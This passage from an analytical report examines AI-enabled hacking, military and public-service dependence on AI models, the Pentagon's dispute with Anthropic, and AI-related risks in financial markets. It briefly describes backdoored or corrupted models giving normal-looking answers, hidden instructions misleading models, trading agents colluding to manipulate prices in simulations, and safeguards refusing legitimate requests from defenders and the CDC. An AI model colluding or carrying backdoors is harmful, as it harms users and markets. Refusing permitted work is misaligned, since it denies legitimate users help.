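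Ordinary safeguards can block defenders because defenders and attackers may make the same requests. Hugging Face first sought help against the July attack from a closed model, one kept on its developer's servers, but the model refused. The company then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Weakening safeguards for everyone would also help attackers. OpenAI reports that its Astra model refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in tests that tried to trick it, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A company that vets users can allow such requests from people it trusts and still refuse them from the public.

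AISI estimated in July that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones at hacking. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) fits that estimate. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became public in November, performed about as well on three new cyber ranges as Mythos 5, which came out in June. If the gap holds, an open-weight model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra will be released sometime between about March and June 2027, and anyone will be able to download it.

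Defenders have to use that time to fix flaws, but they are fixing few in open-source software. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 flaws in Anthropic's public record, with only 217 (0.6%) marked as fixed. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 flaws since September but only 15 fixes. The maintainers of curl, which many programs use to transfer data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities.

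KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that those public figures cover only the reports that Anthropic sends to open-source projects, not the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. This omission probably explains most of the gap between 38,000 and 129,000 flaws. Large companies can pay engineers to fix flaws, but many open-source projects rely on a few volunteers, even though commercial products use a lot of their code.

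### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

The best argument that attackers gain from AI is that they need only one weakness, while defenders have to repair them all. AI can find and exploit flaws day and night, but installing patches still depends on people who can't halt production to do it. Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Lake that AI is making old flaws easier to exploit while defence has not sped up. Publishing a patch can also increase the risk to those who are slow to install it, because an attacker can study the change to learn what the flaw was.

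Defenders have advantages that may matter more in the long run. They can read their own source code, search it for flaws before releasing a product and use the best models first. Once a target installs a good patch, the flaw is permanently removed and the exploit stops working. Defenders can also watch their networks for intruders, and AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* suggests using AI to detect attacks and respond automatically. Yang thinks the attackers' advantage could be temporary, because AI may eventually install urgent patches without interrupting a running website.

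This argument depends partly on whether defenders can find most of the flaws before attackers do. So far, there is little sign that they are running out of flaws to find. Anthropic's public record grew by about 5,000 flaws a month between April and early September, and by about 6,000 a month over the next two months. Better models or wider searches could explain the increase, so a fairer test would be to search the same code repeatedly with the same model and see whether each search finds fewer new flaws.

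The most useful new measurement for settling the question would compare how soon attackers exploit a new flaw with how long most users take to install the patch, separately for cloud companies, hospitals, factories and armed forces. AISI could also rerun Zero Energy with an AI defender that had the same budget as the attacker. Insurers could publish how many of their customers are hacked each year, which would be better evidence than a count of news reports.

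At present, AI probably helps attackers most against organisations that are slow to install patches. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC wants organisations to fix internet-connected systems within hours rather than days, and to disconnect those they can't fix. Many hospitals and factories can't meet that standard, though a large cloud company can come close.

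According to a commentary published by RUSI, if both sides end up with similar tools, the advantage is likely to shift to areas where people can still add something, such as recruiting insiders and attacking machinery through its controls. Stronger software could therefore make bribing a technician or tampering with the cooling system a more attractive way to attack an AI data centre.

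## Armed forces and public services that depend on AI models

When an AI model stops answering or gives wrong answers, the harm depends on how the systems using it respond and whether people can still do the work without it. American forces used commercial AI to help choose targets in the 2026 Iran war. Public services use AI too, but most would suffer far more from losing their ordinary cloud services than from losing AI.

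### Four ways a dependent system fails

| Failure | What the operator sees | Whether staff can take over |
|---|---|---|
| The operator loses access to the model | Error messages or no reply | Yes, if there are enough trained people and they still have the data |
| The supplier withdraws the model | A notice, a blocked account or refused requests | Usually, and another model may be available |
| Someone has corrupted the model | Answers that look normal | Yes, but nobody knows that they need to |
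| An enemy feeds the model misleading inputs | Answers that look normal, from a model that passes its tests | Only if they have another source of information |

An armed force or public service loses access to a model when an attack destroys the data centre that runs it or cuts the connection to it. Staff find out at once, but there may be too few of them to do the work without the model. Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 claims a day, and its staff can process 1,200 a day with the model but only 600 without it. A five-day outage would leave a backlog of 2,000 claims, which would take another ten days to clear. If the office had cut its staff until they could process only 200 claims a day without the model, the backlog would be twice as large.

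A supplier can withdraw a model by ending a contract, forbidding certain uses or obeying a government's order. Countries that rent their AI from abroad are especially vulnerable to this. Clancy and Naugle compare such a country to an air force that flies from borrowed aircraft carriers and could lose access to the carriers.

To check whether a model has been corrupted, staff can redo a random sample of cases without it and compare the results. But if the corruption affects one case in 1,000 and staff recheck 100 cases a day, they will come across an affected case only about once every ten days, and may take it for an ordinary mistake.

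By planting a decoy, forging a document or hiding instructions in a text, an enemy can mislead a model that is working as its makers intended. Putting a person in charge may not help, because they could well draw the same wrong conclusion from the same forged document. A new photograph or a report from a different sensor would be more useful than a second opinion on the old evidence.

### AI targeting in the Iran war

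The American military's main AI system for targeting and logistics is the Maven Smart System, which used Anthropic's model Claude. *Drones Hit Persian Gulf Data Centers* cites a *Washington Post* report that Claude was part of a system that helped select more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. That is about one every 86 seconds, although planners may have prepared many of the targets before the war began. Human analysts check the system's output when lives are at stake. If each check took one analyst ten minutes, seven analysts on duty at all times could keep up with that rate, so real checks were possible, but the report does not show how thorough they were.

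Maven's speed makes it hard to replace with people. *Drones Hit Persian Gulf Data Centers* cites an *Army Times* report that, in exercises, Maven cut the targeting process from 12 hours to less than a minute and 20 people did what had previously taken 2,000. If those 20 had to go back to the old methods, they could do about 1% of the work. The other 1,980 might have moved to different jobs, and newer staff might never have learned to work without Maven.

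The Pentagon's AI chief says the Maven Smart System has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). More than 100,000 personnel now use it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). An enemy who knocked out Maven could therefore disrupt many kinds of work at once, unless the military has kept some of the old systems ready.

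Losing Claude would probably do less damage than losing Maven. Without the language model, users would have to read and summarise more material themselves, but they could still use Maven's maps and databases. If they lost the cloud that holds those databases, a working copy of Claude would be of little use.

Bad information can do great harm even without an enemy's help. In the first wave of attacks on Iran, a bomb destroyed a school and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Preliminary findings indicate that American forces probably dropped it. The school had been part of a nearby naval base about 15 years earlier, so out-of-date target data may have contributed. Nobody has publicly shown that Claude or Maven chose the school, and people working without AI could have made the same mistake from the same records. But a faster process gives people less time to notice that a record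 is old, and an enemy could try to cause such mistakes.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon had to replace Claude for political reasons. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) has the best account of how this began. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two, because it thought that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance.

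These are the main dates, from the court's order, a brief that Anthropic (2026) filed in a second case, and the case record in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gives Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms |
| 27 February | President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase it out |
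| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a "supply chain risk" |
| 5 March | The Pentagon's chief information officer orders staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| 26 March | The California court temporarily blocks a designation made under one law |
| 27 August | The same court rules that designation and the wider ban unlawful |
| 25 September | A federal appeals court in Washington upholds a designation made under a different law, by two votes to one |
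| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

The Pentagon can keep removing Claude because the September ruling left one designation in force. The case was still open in November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear it.

Anthropic refused to allow two uses of Claude, and the government then banned all the company's products. At the February meeting, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. For an analyst who relied on Claude, it made little difference whether the company or the government had ended the arrangement.

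The removal took longer than the planned 180 days, which ended on 1 September. Ten days later, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon was still moving classified work to other models. The process therefore took about seven months, even though Anthropic had offered to help and the Pentagon could keep using Claude in the meantime. The temporary court order in March may have caused some of the delay. Even so, an armed force that lost its main model overnight would probably need months to replace it fully, unless it had already tested another model in the same software.

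The court cases also dealt with whether a supplier could switch off a model during a battle. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the case against Anthropic, warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during operations. The California court found that it could not. Anthropic hands over a finished model, which does not change on its own, and afterwards the company cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. Anthropic did not even have a technical means of enforcing the ban on autonomous weapons, which was only a promise in a contract. The government eventually accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model and relied on the argument that it could not trust Anthropic.

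This protection applies only to customers who run the model on computers that the supplier does not control. A company that uses Claude through Anthropic's service can lose access immediately. If a customer runs its copy on rented cloud servers, the cloud company could still cut it off.

The appeals court was more sympathetic to the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that it had "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The two courts' views are easier to reconcile if the fear is about future versions. A supplier can't change the copy a customer already has, but it could put something unwanted into the next version, which the customer will want because old models quickly become outdated. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it,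 but such tests are poor at finding backdoors.

But that risk comes with every supplier, and the California case produced little evidence that Anthropic was more likely than others to sabotage its own product. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. In April, officials were discussing how to use the company's newer Mythos model.

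The America First Policy Institute, which backed the Pentagon in court, makes a better argument for the government's side in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. It argues that a supplier's power to withhold or alter access is an operational risk even if the supplier does not intend sabotage. This is true, but it is mainly a reason to have several suppliers. By the end of August the Pentagon's general AI portal offered Grok and ChatGPT as well as Google's Gemini, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. With three suppliers, staff can keep working if one drops out. They can also put the same question to two models and investigate when the answers differ, which might expose a corrupted model. But having three models does not protect against losing a cloud that runs them all.

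### Military clouds and the Cloud One breach

The American military buys much of its computing from commercial cloud companies. Its Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability is a set of contracts worth up to $9 billion with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Kahn (2026) writes in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that it runs on the same commercial infrastructure as banks and ride-hailing apps. Amazon's cloud also ran Claude for some intelligence work. Iran's strikes in March are not known to have interrupted that work or any other American military computing.

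Hackers broke into Cloud One, the platform on which the US Air Force runs scores of applications, according to five anonymous sources in a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times (*Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*, 2026). The applications cover pay, personnel, maintenance and logistics, and include a system that tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 locations. The Air Force found the intrusion during an upgrade in late October or November. It is not known who the hackers were, how long they had been inside or whether they stole anything.

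One of the sources said the hackers had exploited a software flaw to reach Cloud One's control plane, which the source compared to a universal remote. In theory, such access could let them check which aircraft were ready to fly or track spare parts. An intruder with enough control might also stop applications or change records, and a false record of where missiles are stored could do more harm than a missing one. There is no evidence that the Cloud One hackers did any of this.

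The known disruption came from the response to the breach. The Air Force blocked updates and paused the transfer of more applications to Cloud One, and some users lost their administrator rights. These are sensible precautions when nobody knows what an intruder has changed, but the block on updates stopped staff from fixing other serious software flaws that had just become public. An attacker can therefore make a military system less useful just by giving its owner a reason to distrust it.

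Cloud One is an example of dependence on cloud computing, with AI playing a small part at most. Its applications would need servers, logins and databases even if none of them used AI, and the report does not describe damage to any model.

### How an attack on a shared cloud could be misread

Cloud-Based Command and Control (CBC2), a Cloud One application, helps defend North America from air attack. According to the US Air Force's *ABMS moves forward on cloud-based C2*, it combines more than 750 radar feeds on one screen and suggests courses of action to its operators. Its main user is NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks. The Western Air Defense Sector says CBC2 replaces older command systems and uses AI to help staff follow what is happening in the air.

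During a crisis, CBC2's screens could go blank, or its operators could learn that an intruder controls the cloud it runs on. The intruder might be a spy after maintenance records who doesn't know that air defence runs on the same platform. But the operators can't tell what the intruder wants, and a state would also blind an enemy's radar just before sending bombers or cruise missiles, some of which can carry nuclear weapons. If leaders assumed that such an attack was coming, they might disperse their own nuclear forces or put them on alert, and the other side could take that as preparation for an attack.

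Nuclear strategists worried about this problem before armed forces moved to commercial clouds. In *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued that a state could mistake attacks on systems with both nuclear and conventional roles for the start of a nuclear war. The American nuclear policy review of the same year listed attacks on warning systems among the non-nuclear attacks that might lead the United States to use nuclear weapons.

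Only part of this scenario is documented. Public sources establish that CBC2 uses Cloud One and that NORAD uses CBC2, and hackers reportedly reached Cloud One's control plane. The sources do not establish that the hackers reached CBC2 itself. They describe CBC2 as an air-defence system, and nothing in them suggests that the satellites and long-range radars that would detect a ballistic missile attack depend on Cloud One. There is also no public sign that any official mistook the breach for preparation for war.

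Those separate sensors are the best reason to think that a false alarm would be caught in time. If CBC2 failed but the satellites detected no launches, commanders would have good evidence that no missile attack was under way. The evidence would be weaker for cruise missiles, which are harder to detect from space. A ballistic missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, whereas investigators were still assessing the damage to Cloud One weeks after finding the breach. The danger therefore seems small in peacetime but more serious during a war, when an attack is already plausible and other sensors may be failing too.

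### Power, health and government services

Reports of damage to civilian life in 2026 often mix dependence on AI models with dependence on ordinary computing. One way to separate them is to ask whether a service would still work if people did the AI model's job using the same databases, networks and logins. If it would, though more slowly, the service depends on AI for speed but needs ordinary computing to run at all. The bank payments that failed in the Gulf and the taxis that Yandex's customers could not order would have needed the damaged data centres even if AI models did not exist.

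The AWS outage of October 2025 was also a failure of ordinary cloud computing. It began with an error in the automated system that manages the internet addresses of a database service. By AWS's account, the database was unavailable for just under three hours, but customers had trouble starting new servers for 14 hours. The organisations affected included Britain's tax authority and the AI search company Perplexity, whose users lost their AI service because of the database fault.

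Ma reports that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays welfare benefits, took many of its services offline on 27 November 2026, and that officials would not rule out a cyber-attack. The US Treasury's financial crimes unit also had to take some services offline that month because of a possible cyber-attack. Neither case is known to involve AI.

The ban on Anthropic is a better test of what happens when agencies lose only AI, because civilian agencies gave up Claude within days but kept their other computer systems. On 27 February, the agency that runs the government's shared AI platform suspended all of Anthropic's models there, and the government's personnel office blocked Claude. The Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable Claude, and on 2 March it told employees to "understand dependencies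 and identify potential alternatives". The department apparently didn't have a full list of the work that relied on Claude when it decided to disable the model.

The California court does not mention any public service that stopped because of the ban. This is weak evidence that none did, since the judge was deciding whether the ban was legal and did not need to measure its effects on the public. But it is consistent with most staff using Claude for drafting, coding and research, and being able to do the work themselves or switch to another company's model. The effect would be worse in an agency that had given a whole process to an AI agent and dismissed the people who used to run it.

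The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large network of hospitals, also suspended access to Claude on 3 March. A doctor who loses an AI note-taker can type the notes, but a hospital that can't open its patient records may have to delay treatment. A model that is still running can also fail a health agency by refusing its requests, and even a few days of refusals could matter during an epidemic. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that Claude refused some of its requests. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, whose safeguards were not designed for an agency that legitimately needs to ask about dangerous diseases. Anthropic and its partners worked with the government to fix the problem.

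Power companies have more reason to keep AI away from direct control, because a wrong command can damage machinery or injure people. In December 2025, CISA and security agencies from several allied countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, guidance on adding AI to the computers that control physical equipment. It advises operators not to rely on language models for safety decisions, to keep people responsible for those decisions, and to make sure the plant can keep running safely if the AI fails. It also recommends sending data out of the control network for AI to analyse instead of giving the AI permanent access to that network.

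A power company that followed this advice could keep supplying electricity if it lost its AI model. If it used the model to predict demand, for example, it could go back to an older statistical forecast and keep more generators in reserve until the model returned, though this would cost money. A corrupted model would be more dangerous if staff were used to accepting its recommendations. They might keep a generator running when it needed repair, or schedule too little power for a cold evening. Separate equipment that automatically disconnects overloaded lines would limit the damage, as long as the AI could not change that equipment's settings.

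The guidance also warns that staff may lose the skills to run a plant by hand if AI does the work for years. Keeping those skills costs money every year and brings no visible benefit until something breaks. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that the expense could be worthwhile for whole countries, because AI accidents will keep happening and even a modest advantage in coping with them could add up over time. He bases this on scenarios, so the size of the advantage is hard to know. A hospital or power company can get a better estimate of its own ability to cope by switching off its model for a day, with the older system ready, and measuring how much of the work its staff can still do.

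## Financial markets that depend on AI models

A trading firm that loses its AI model may not have time to carry on more slowly, as a hospital usually can, because prices can fall several per cent before anyone works out what went wrong. The harm also spreads to other firms, because selling in a hurry lowers the value of what they own. An attacker could cause disorder by cutting off a cloud service or model that many firms use, making their models err at the same moment, or feeding false news to automated traders.

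### Losing a shared supplier

Market makers are firms that constantly offer to buy and sell, and profit from the small gap between the two prices. To do this safely they need up-to-date estimates of their own risk. If the cloud service that calculates them goes down, a cautious market maker withdraws its offers. When several do so at once, the market loses liquidity, which means that even a moderate sale made quickly can move the price a long way.

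A bank that loses its fraud model has a different problem. Suppose the model picks out 2,000 of a million daily payments for staff to check. If the bank falls back on a cruder rule that picks out 20,000, and staff can still check only 2,000, another 18,000 customers a day have to wait. The bank could let those payments through instead and accept more fraud. (The payment failures that followed the bombing in the Gulf and Russia had a simpler cause, the loss of ordinary computers.)

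Financial firms depend on a few suppliers. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) summarises a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator, in which the three largest providers had 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. The figure for cloud services was 73% in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), though the categories may not match exactly. Outside suppliers now provide 53% of the AI systems that firms consider most important, up from 35% two years earlier. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026) ("Three Worries About AI Trading") reports that only 24% of firms said they understood these systems well, and that 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances.

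The 79% and 73% figures count relationships, so a contract to host a bank's website may count as much as one to run its trading system. Each big cloud company has many regions, so bombing one region would not cut off all its customers. A faulty update or a control-plane failure could affect more of them.

Firms have somewhat more choice of models. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) describes a worldwide survey in which 76% of industry respondents used OpenAI's models, 57% used Google's and 35% used Anthropic's. These shares add up to more than 100%, so many firms must be using more than one supplier, although they may not have tested whether one model can replace another.

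ChatGPT outages give some evidence of how losing a model affects a market. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) cites a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, who compared share trading during these outages with trading at other times. They found that trading volume, price swings and the gap between buying and selling prices all fell during outages, probably because some investors who used ChatGPT to digest news stopped trading until it came back. The outages calmed the market a little, but they only took away a tool for digesting news. Losing the systems that price and place trades would be much worse.

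### The same mistake at every firm

Suppose ten firms each use a model that fails on 1% of days. What happens to the market depends on whether the failures have a common cause. With 250 trading days a year, the arithmetic is:

| Arrangement | Chance that a given firm fails today | Chance that all ten fail today | Days a year with at least one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent models | 1% | 1 in 10<sup>20</sup> | 24 |
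| One shared model | 1% | 1% | 2.5 |
| Separate models, with a tenth of each firm's failures due to a shared cause | 1% | 0.1% | 22 |

Each firm's own risk is the same in every row, so a firm has no reason of its own to avoid the popular model, and a regulator who inspects firms one by one will see nothing wrong. Sharing a model even reduces the number of days with at least one failure. But ten firms that share a model all fail together two or three times a year, which practically never happens to ten firms with independent models.

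The last row is probably the most realistic, since firms that build their own models may still buy the same data or start from the same pre-trained model. Even that small overlap makes all ten fail together about once every four years.

A mistake does more damage when many firms make it at once, because the firms that would normally correct it are making it too. If one firm's model wrongly decides that a bond is worthless, other firms buy the bond cheaply and the price recovers. If every firm's model decides so, nobody is left to buy. Something similar happened in August 2007, when several computer-driven hedge funds lost heavily within three days although the wider stock market moved much less. The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo concluded that one or more funds had probably sold a large portfolio quickly, which hurt others with similar holdings and made them sell too.

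An attacker could try to cause such a day. A backdoor in a widely used model might make every firm's copy misjudge the same news, and each firm would at first think its own system had a fault. This is conjecture. Firms that share a language model give it different data and instructions, so they would not all make identical trades.

Nobody knows how similar the firms' models are. When the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, surveyed its members in early 2025, few collected data on whether AI was making firms trade alike.

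The Bank of England has become more worried about AI trading agents during 2026. *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor, is concerned that the agents might react in unison. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Jonathan Hall of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee raised collusion as a further concern in November. Agents might be able to collude without communicating. In a simulation at the Wharton business school, trading programs that kept responding to each other's moves could gradually end up manipulating prices together. A simulation can't show how often this would happen among real firms with human supervisors.

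### The flash crash of 2010

Simple programs have already crashed a market by reacting to one another. A joint report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission reconstructed the crash, which happened in New York on 6 May 2010.

At 2.32 p.m., with investors already nervous about Greek debt, an investment company started an automated sale of 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose programs may hold a position for only seconds, bought some of the contracts and quickly traded them back and forth with each other. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster, even though few new buyers had arrived.

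The futures fell by more than 5% between 2:41 and 2:45 p.m. The Dow Jones index of leading shares was at one point down 998 points, or about 9%, on the day. Many market makers stopped trading or offered absurd prices, and some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Seconds before 2:45:30, an automatic safeguard paused the futures market for five seconds. Buyers returned, and by about 3 p.m. most shares were back near their earlier prices. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

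Some manipulation did take place that day, although no one had disabled a computer. Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, later pleaded guilty to fraud and to spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. Researchers disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

### The false Associated Press post of 2013

At 1.07 p.m. New York time on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Twitter account of the Associated Press, an American news agency, to falsely report two explosions at the White House and an injury to President Obama. The Dow fell by more than 140 points, about 1%, in roughly two minutes. The companies in the S&P 500 briefly lost about $136 billion in market value. Prices had recovered by 1.13 p.m. because the agency and the White House quickly denied the story. A group called the Syrian Electronic Army, which supported Syria's government,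 claimed responsibility.

Some of the selling came from programs that scanned the news for alarming words. A modern language model might do better, since it could check whether other outlets were also reporting an explosion. But checking takes time, and if the story is true, a firm that waits will sell at a worse price. An attacker could also plant the story in several places at once, with convincing pictures. In May 2023, a fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon, probably made with AI, coincided with a fall of about 0.3% in the S&P 500 that lasted a few minutes.

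Reporters can check a rumour of damage to the White House by looking at the building. A rumour that a bank has hidden losses would take much longer to disprove, and depositors could empty the bank in the meantime. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California withdrew $42 billion in one day in March 2023. They had good reason to worry, but a convincing false story could start a similar run, and a bank that failed as a result would not recover when the story was disproved, as a share price can.

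### How far finance uses AI now

Computers have traded shares for decades. Many of their programs follow fixed rules, as the one that began the 2010 sale did. Others use machine learning, which finds patterns in past data to predict a price or spot a suspicious payment. Language models, and the agents built on them, are much newer in finance and have far less power to act. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) and the British survey give this picture:

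| Activity | Older algorithms and machine learning | Language models and agents |
|---|---|---|
| Trading | Placing orders at high speed, forecasting price swings, choosing portfolios | Research for human traders; trials of agents that scan news and prepare orders |
| Credit | Scoring borrowers and warning of likely defaults | Reading accounts and drafting loan proposals for staff |
| Payments | Checking identities and monitoring transactions | Few firms expect agents to start payments within a year |
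| Fraud control | Judging payments as they happen | Proposing new detection rules for staff to approve |

The Financial Stability Board found "little evidence" of generative AI trading entirely by itself. 凤凰网, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades. The report presumably refers to generative AI, because large trading firms have used automated strategies for years.

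Firms already trust older systems with important decisions. Some banks let machine learning approve or refuse applications for credit cards and car loans. One large bank checks more than 80 million signals a day for fraud, and a new AI agent has helped write or update three-quarters of its card-fraud rules. The bank's fraud losses fell by over 20% in a year. Staff approve every new rule, so they can catch a bad one before it blocks thousands of honest customers.

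In the British survey, 86% of 196 firms used AI of some kind. Among the 105 that answered the full set of questions, 80% had AI agents, but only 2%, about two firms, had agents that could act broadly on their own. No more than 9% expected to let agents carry out trades, start payments or approve decisions about customers within the next year. The firms reported these figures themselves, and a small sample could miss the few trading firms that matter most. Two very large firms with autonomous agents could also move a market more than a hundred small ones.

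At present, an attack that disabled a popular language model would mainly slow down analysts and programmers. Losing a cloud provider could do far more harm, because it might stop the older models that score payments and manage risk. The harm from losing a language model could grow quickly if firms that have become comfortable with agents start letting them trade.

### The Binance theft

Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, lost $6.34 billion on 29 October 2026. It lost most of that in about 20 minutes, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Gone in 20 minutes* (2026).

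*Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) summarises the company's account of the attack, which took months to prepare. In June an engineer downloaded malicious software while trying to install a popular AI coding tool. Security staff found the software and replaced the device, but the hackers had already learned about the engineer's team. In September a fake recruiter persuaded an engineer to download a job-interview exercise that contained more malicious code. The hackers later took over two more devices and reached the internal service that authorises transfers, so Binance's own system approved the thefts.

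The first transfers, of nearly $400 million, set off an alert. Another $1.4 billion in bitcoin left while staff were investigating, and about 50 more transfers followed. Binance lost time because it had to invent procedures for cutting off access during the theft, while an average of about $300 million was leaving every minute. Working with other companies, Binance froze about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total. It said that its reserve fund and other resources would cover customers' losses.

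Radcliffe reports in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* that the FBI blamed the theft on a North Korean campaign called TraderTraitor. North Korea denied it.

The company lists compromised internal AI tools among the hackers' methods, but does not suggest that a model made a bad trade or approved the transfers. The theft is therefore better evidence of the danger of a compromised approval system than of the danger of depending on AI. If a bank let an AI agent authorise payments, though, that agent would be just as attractive a target. A strict hourly limit on outgoing funds would help in both cases, because it works even when the approval system is compromised.

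### Trading halts

After the 2010 flash crash, American regulators tightened the rules that pause trading. If the S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% below the previous day's close, trading usually stops for 15 minutes, and after a fall of 20% it stops for the day. Separate limits pause trading in individual shares whose prices move too far too fast. The S&P 500 fell as much as 8.6% in the 2010 crash, so today's rules would have paused trading before the market reached its low. The fall after the false Associated Press post was far too small to trigger a market-wide halt.

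A trading halt works best when people can use it to find out what is wrong. Fifteen minutes is enough to disprove a false report of an attack on the White House, but probably not to discover that a model has a backdoor. A firm that doesn't know about the backdoor may switch the same model back on when trading resumes.

A trading halt can also cause the selling it is meant to stop. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that closed the stock market for the day after a 7% fall. Investors rushed to sell before a halt began, the market closed early twice in four days, and the authorities abandoned the rule. Currencies and cryptocurrencies trade around the clock on many platforms, and no single authority can halt trading on all of them.

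Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) describes a more selective idea of switching off the faulty AI and leaving the market open. However, it is difficult to know which AI is faulty. If regulators switched off market makers' models along with the sellers', they would remove the remaining buyers.

### Exit plans, stress tests and rules for suppliers

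An exit plan sets out how a firm would move its work to another supplier. It is of little use until the firm has tried it, because a new model may give different answers and need months of testing. A plan that works for one firm may also fail if many firms use it at once. If ten firms all intend to move to the same second cloud, that cloud needs enough spare capacity for all ten on the day the first cloud fails.

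Stress tests have a similar weakness when regulators test firms one at a time, since a firm can look safe if the test assumes that others will buy what it sells. In an exercise that ended in 2024, the Bank of England asked about 50 firms how they would respond to a market shock, then told them the likely combined effect and asked again. Regulators could test AI in a similar way by running one invented crisis through many firms' models and counting how many tried to sell the same asset, though the result would go out of date as firms changed their models.

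The EU has the more developed rules for suppliers. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to financial firms since January 2025 and requires them to have exit plans for technology that supports important functions. European supervisors can inspect suppliers they designate as critical, and can fine one that refuses to cooperate up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay. They can recommend safety improvements but cannot directly order a supplier to make them. Their first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It did not include OpenAI or Anthropic, so a bank that bought a model directly from either was relying on a supplier that these supervisors did not oversee.

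Britain gave its regulators similar powers from January 2025, but they apply only to suppliers that the Treasury has designated. In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had designated none, and accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach to AI. Breeden (2026) rejected that description of the Bank of England in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. *Agents of Change* (2026), from the technology industry's trade body techUK, also called for faster progress, and for more planning for how firms could replace a supplier.

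Rules of this kind cannot stop a missile, but supervisors could press a cloud company to show that it can keep serving its banks after losing a whole region. Such a test would have been useful to Amazon's customers in Bahrain.

### Whether a state would gain by disrupting markets

A state that depends on the same markets as its enemy would damage itself by wrecking them. China has more than $3 trillion in foreign reserves, much of it in dollars, and its factories need customers abroad. A long American financial crisis would cost China a great deal, so in peacetime it has little reason to cause one.

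War could weaken this restraint. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. If China expected the same treatment in a war over Taiwan, it would have less to lose from a crash in American markets. Russia and Iran are already largely cut off from Western finance, though both would lose oil revenue if a crisis reduced demand.

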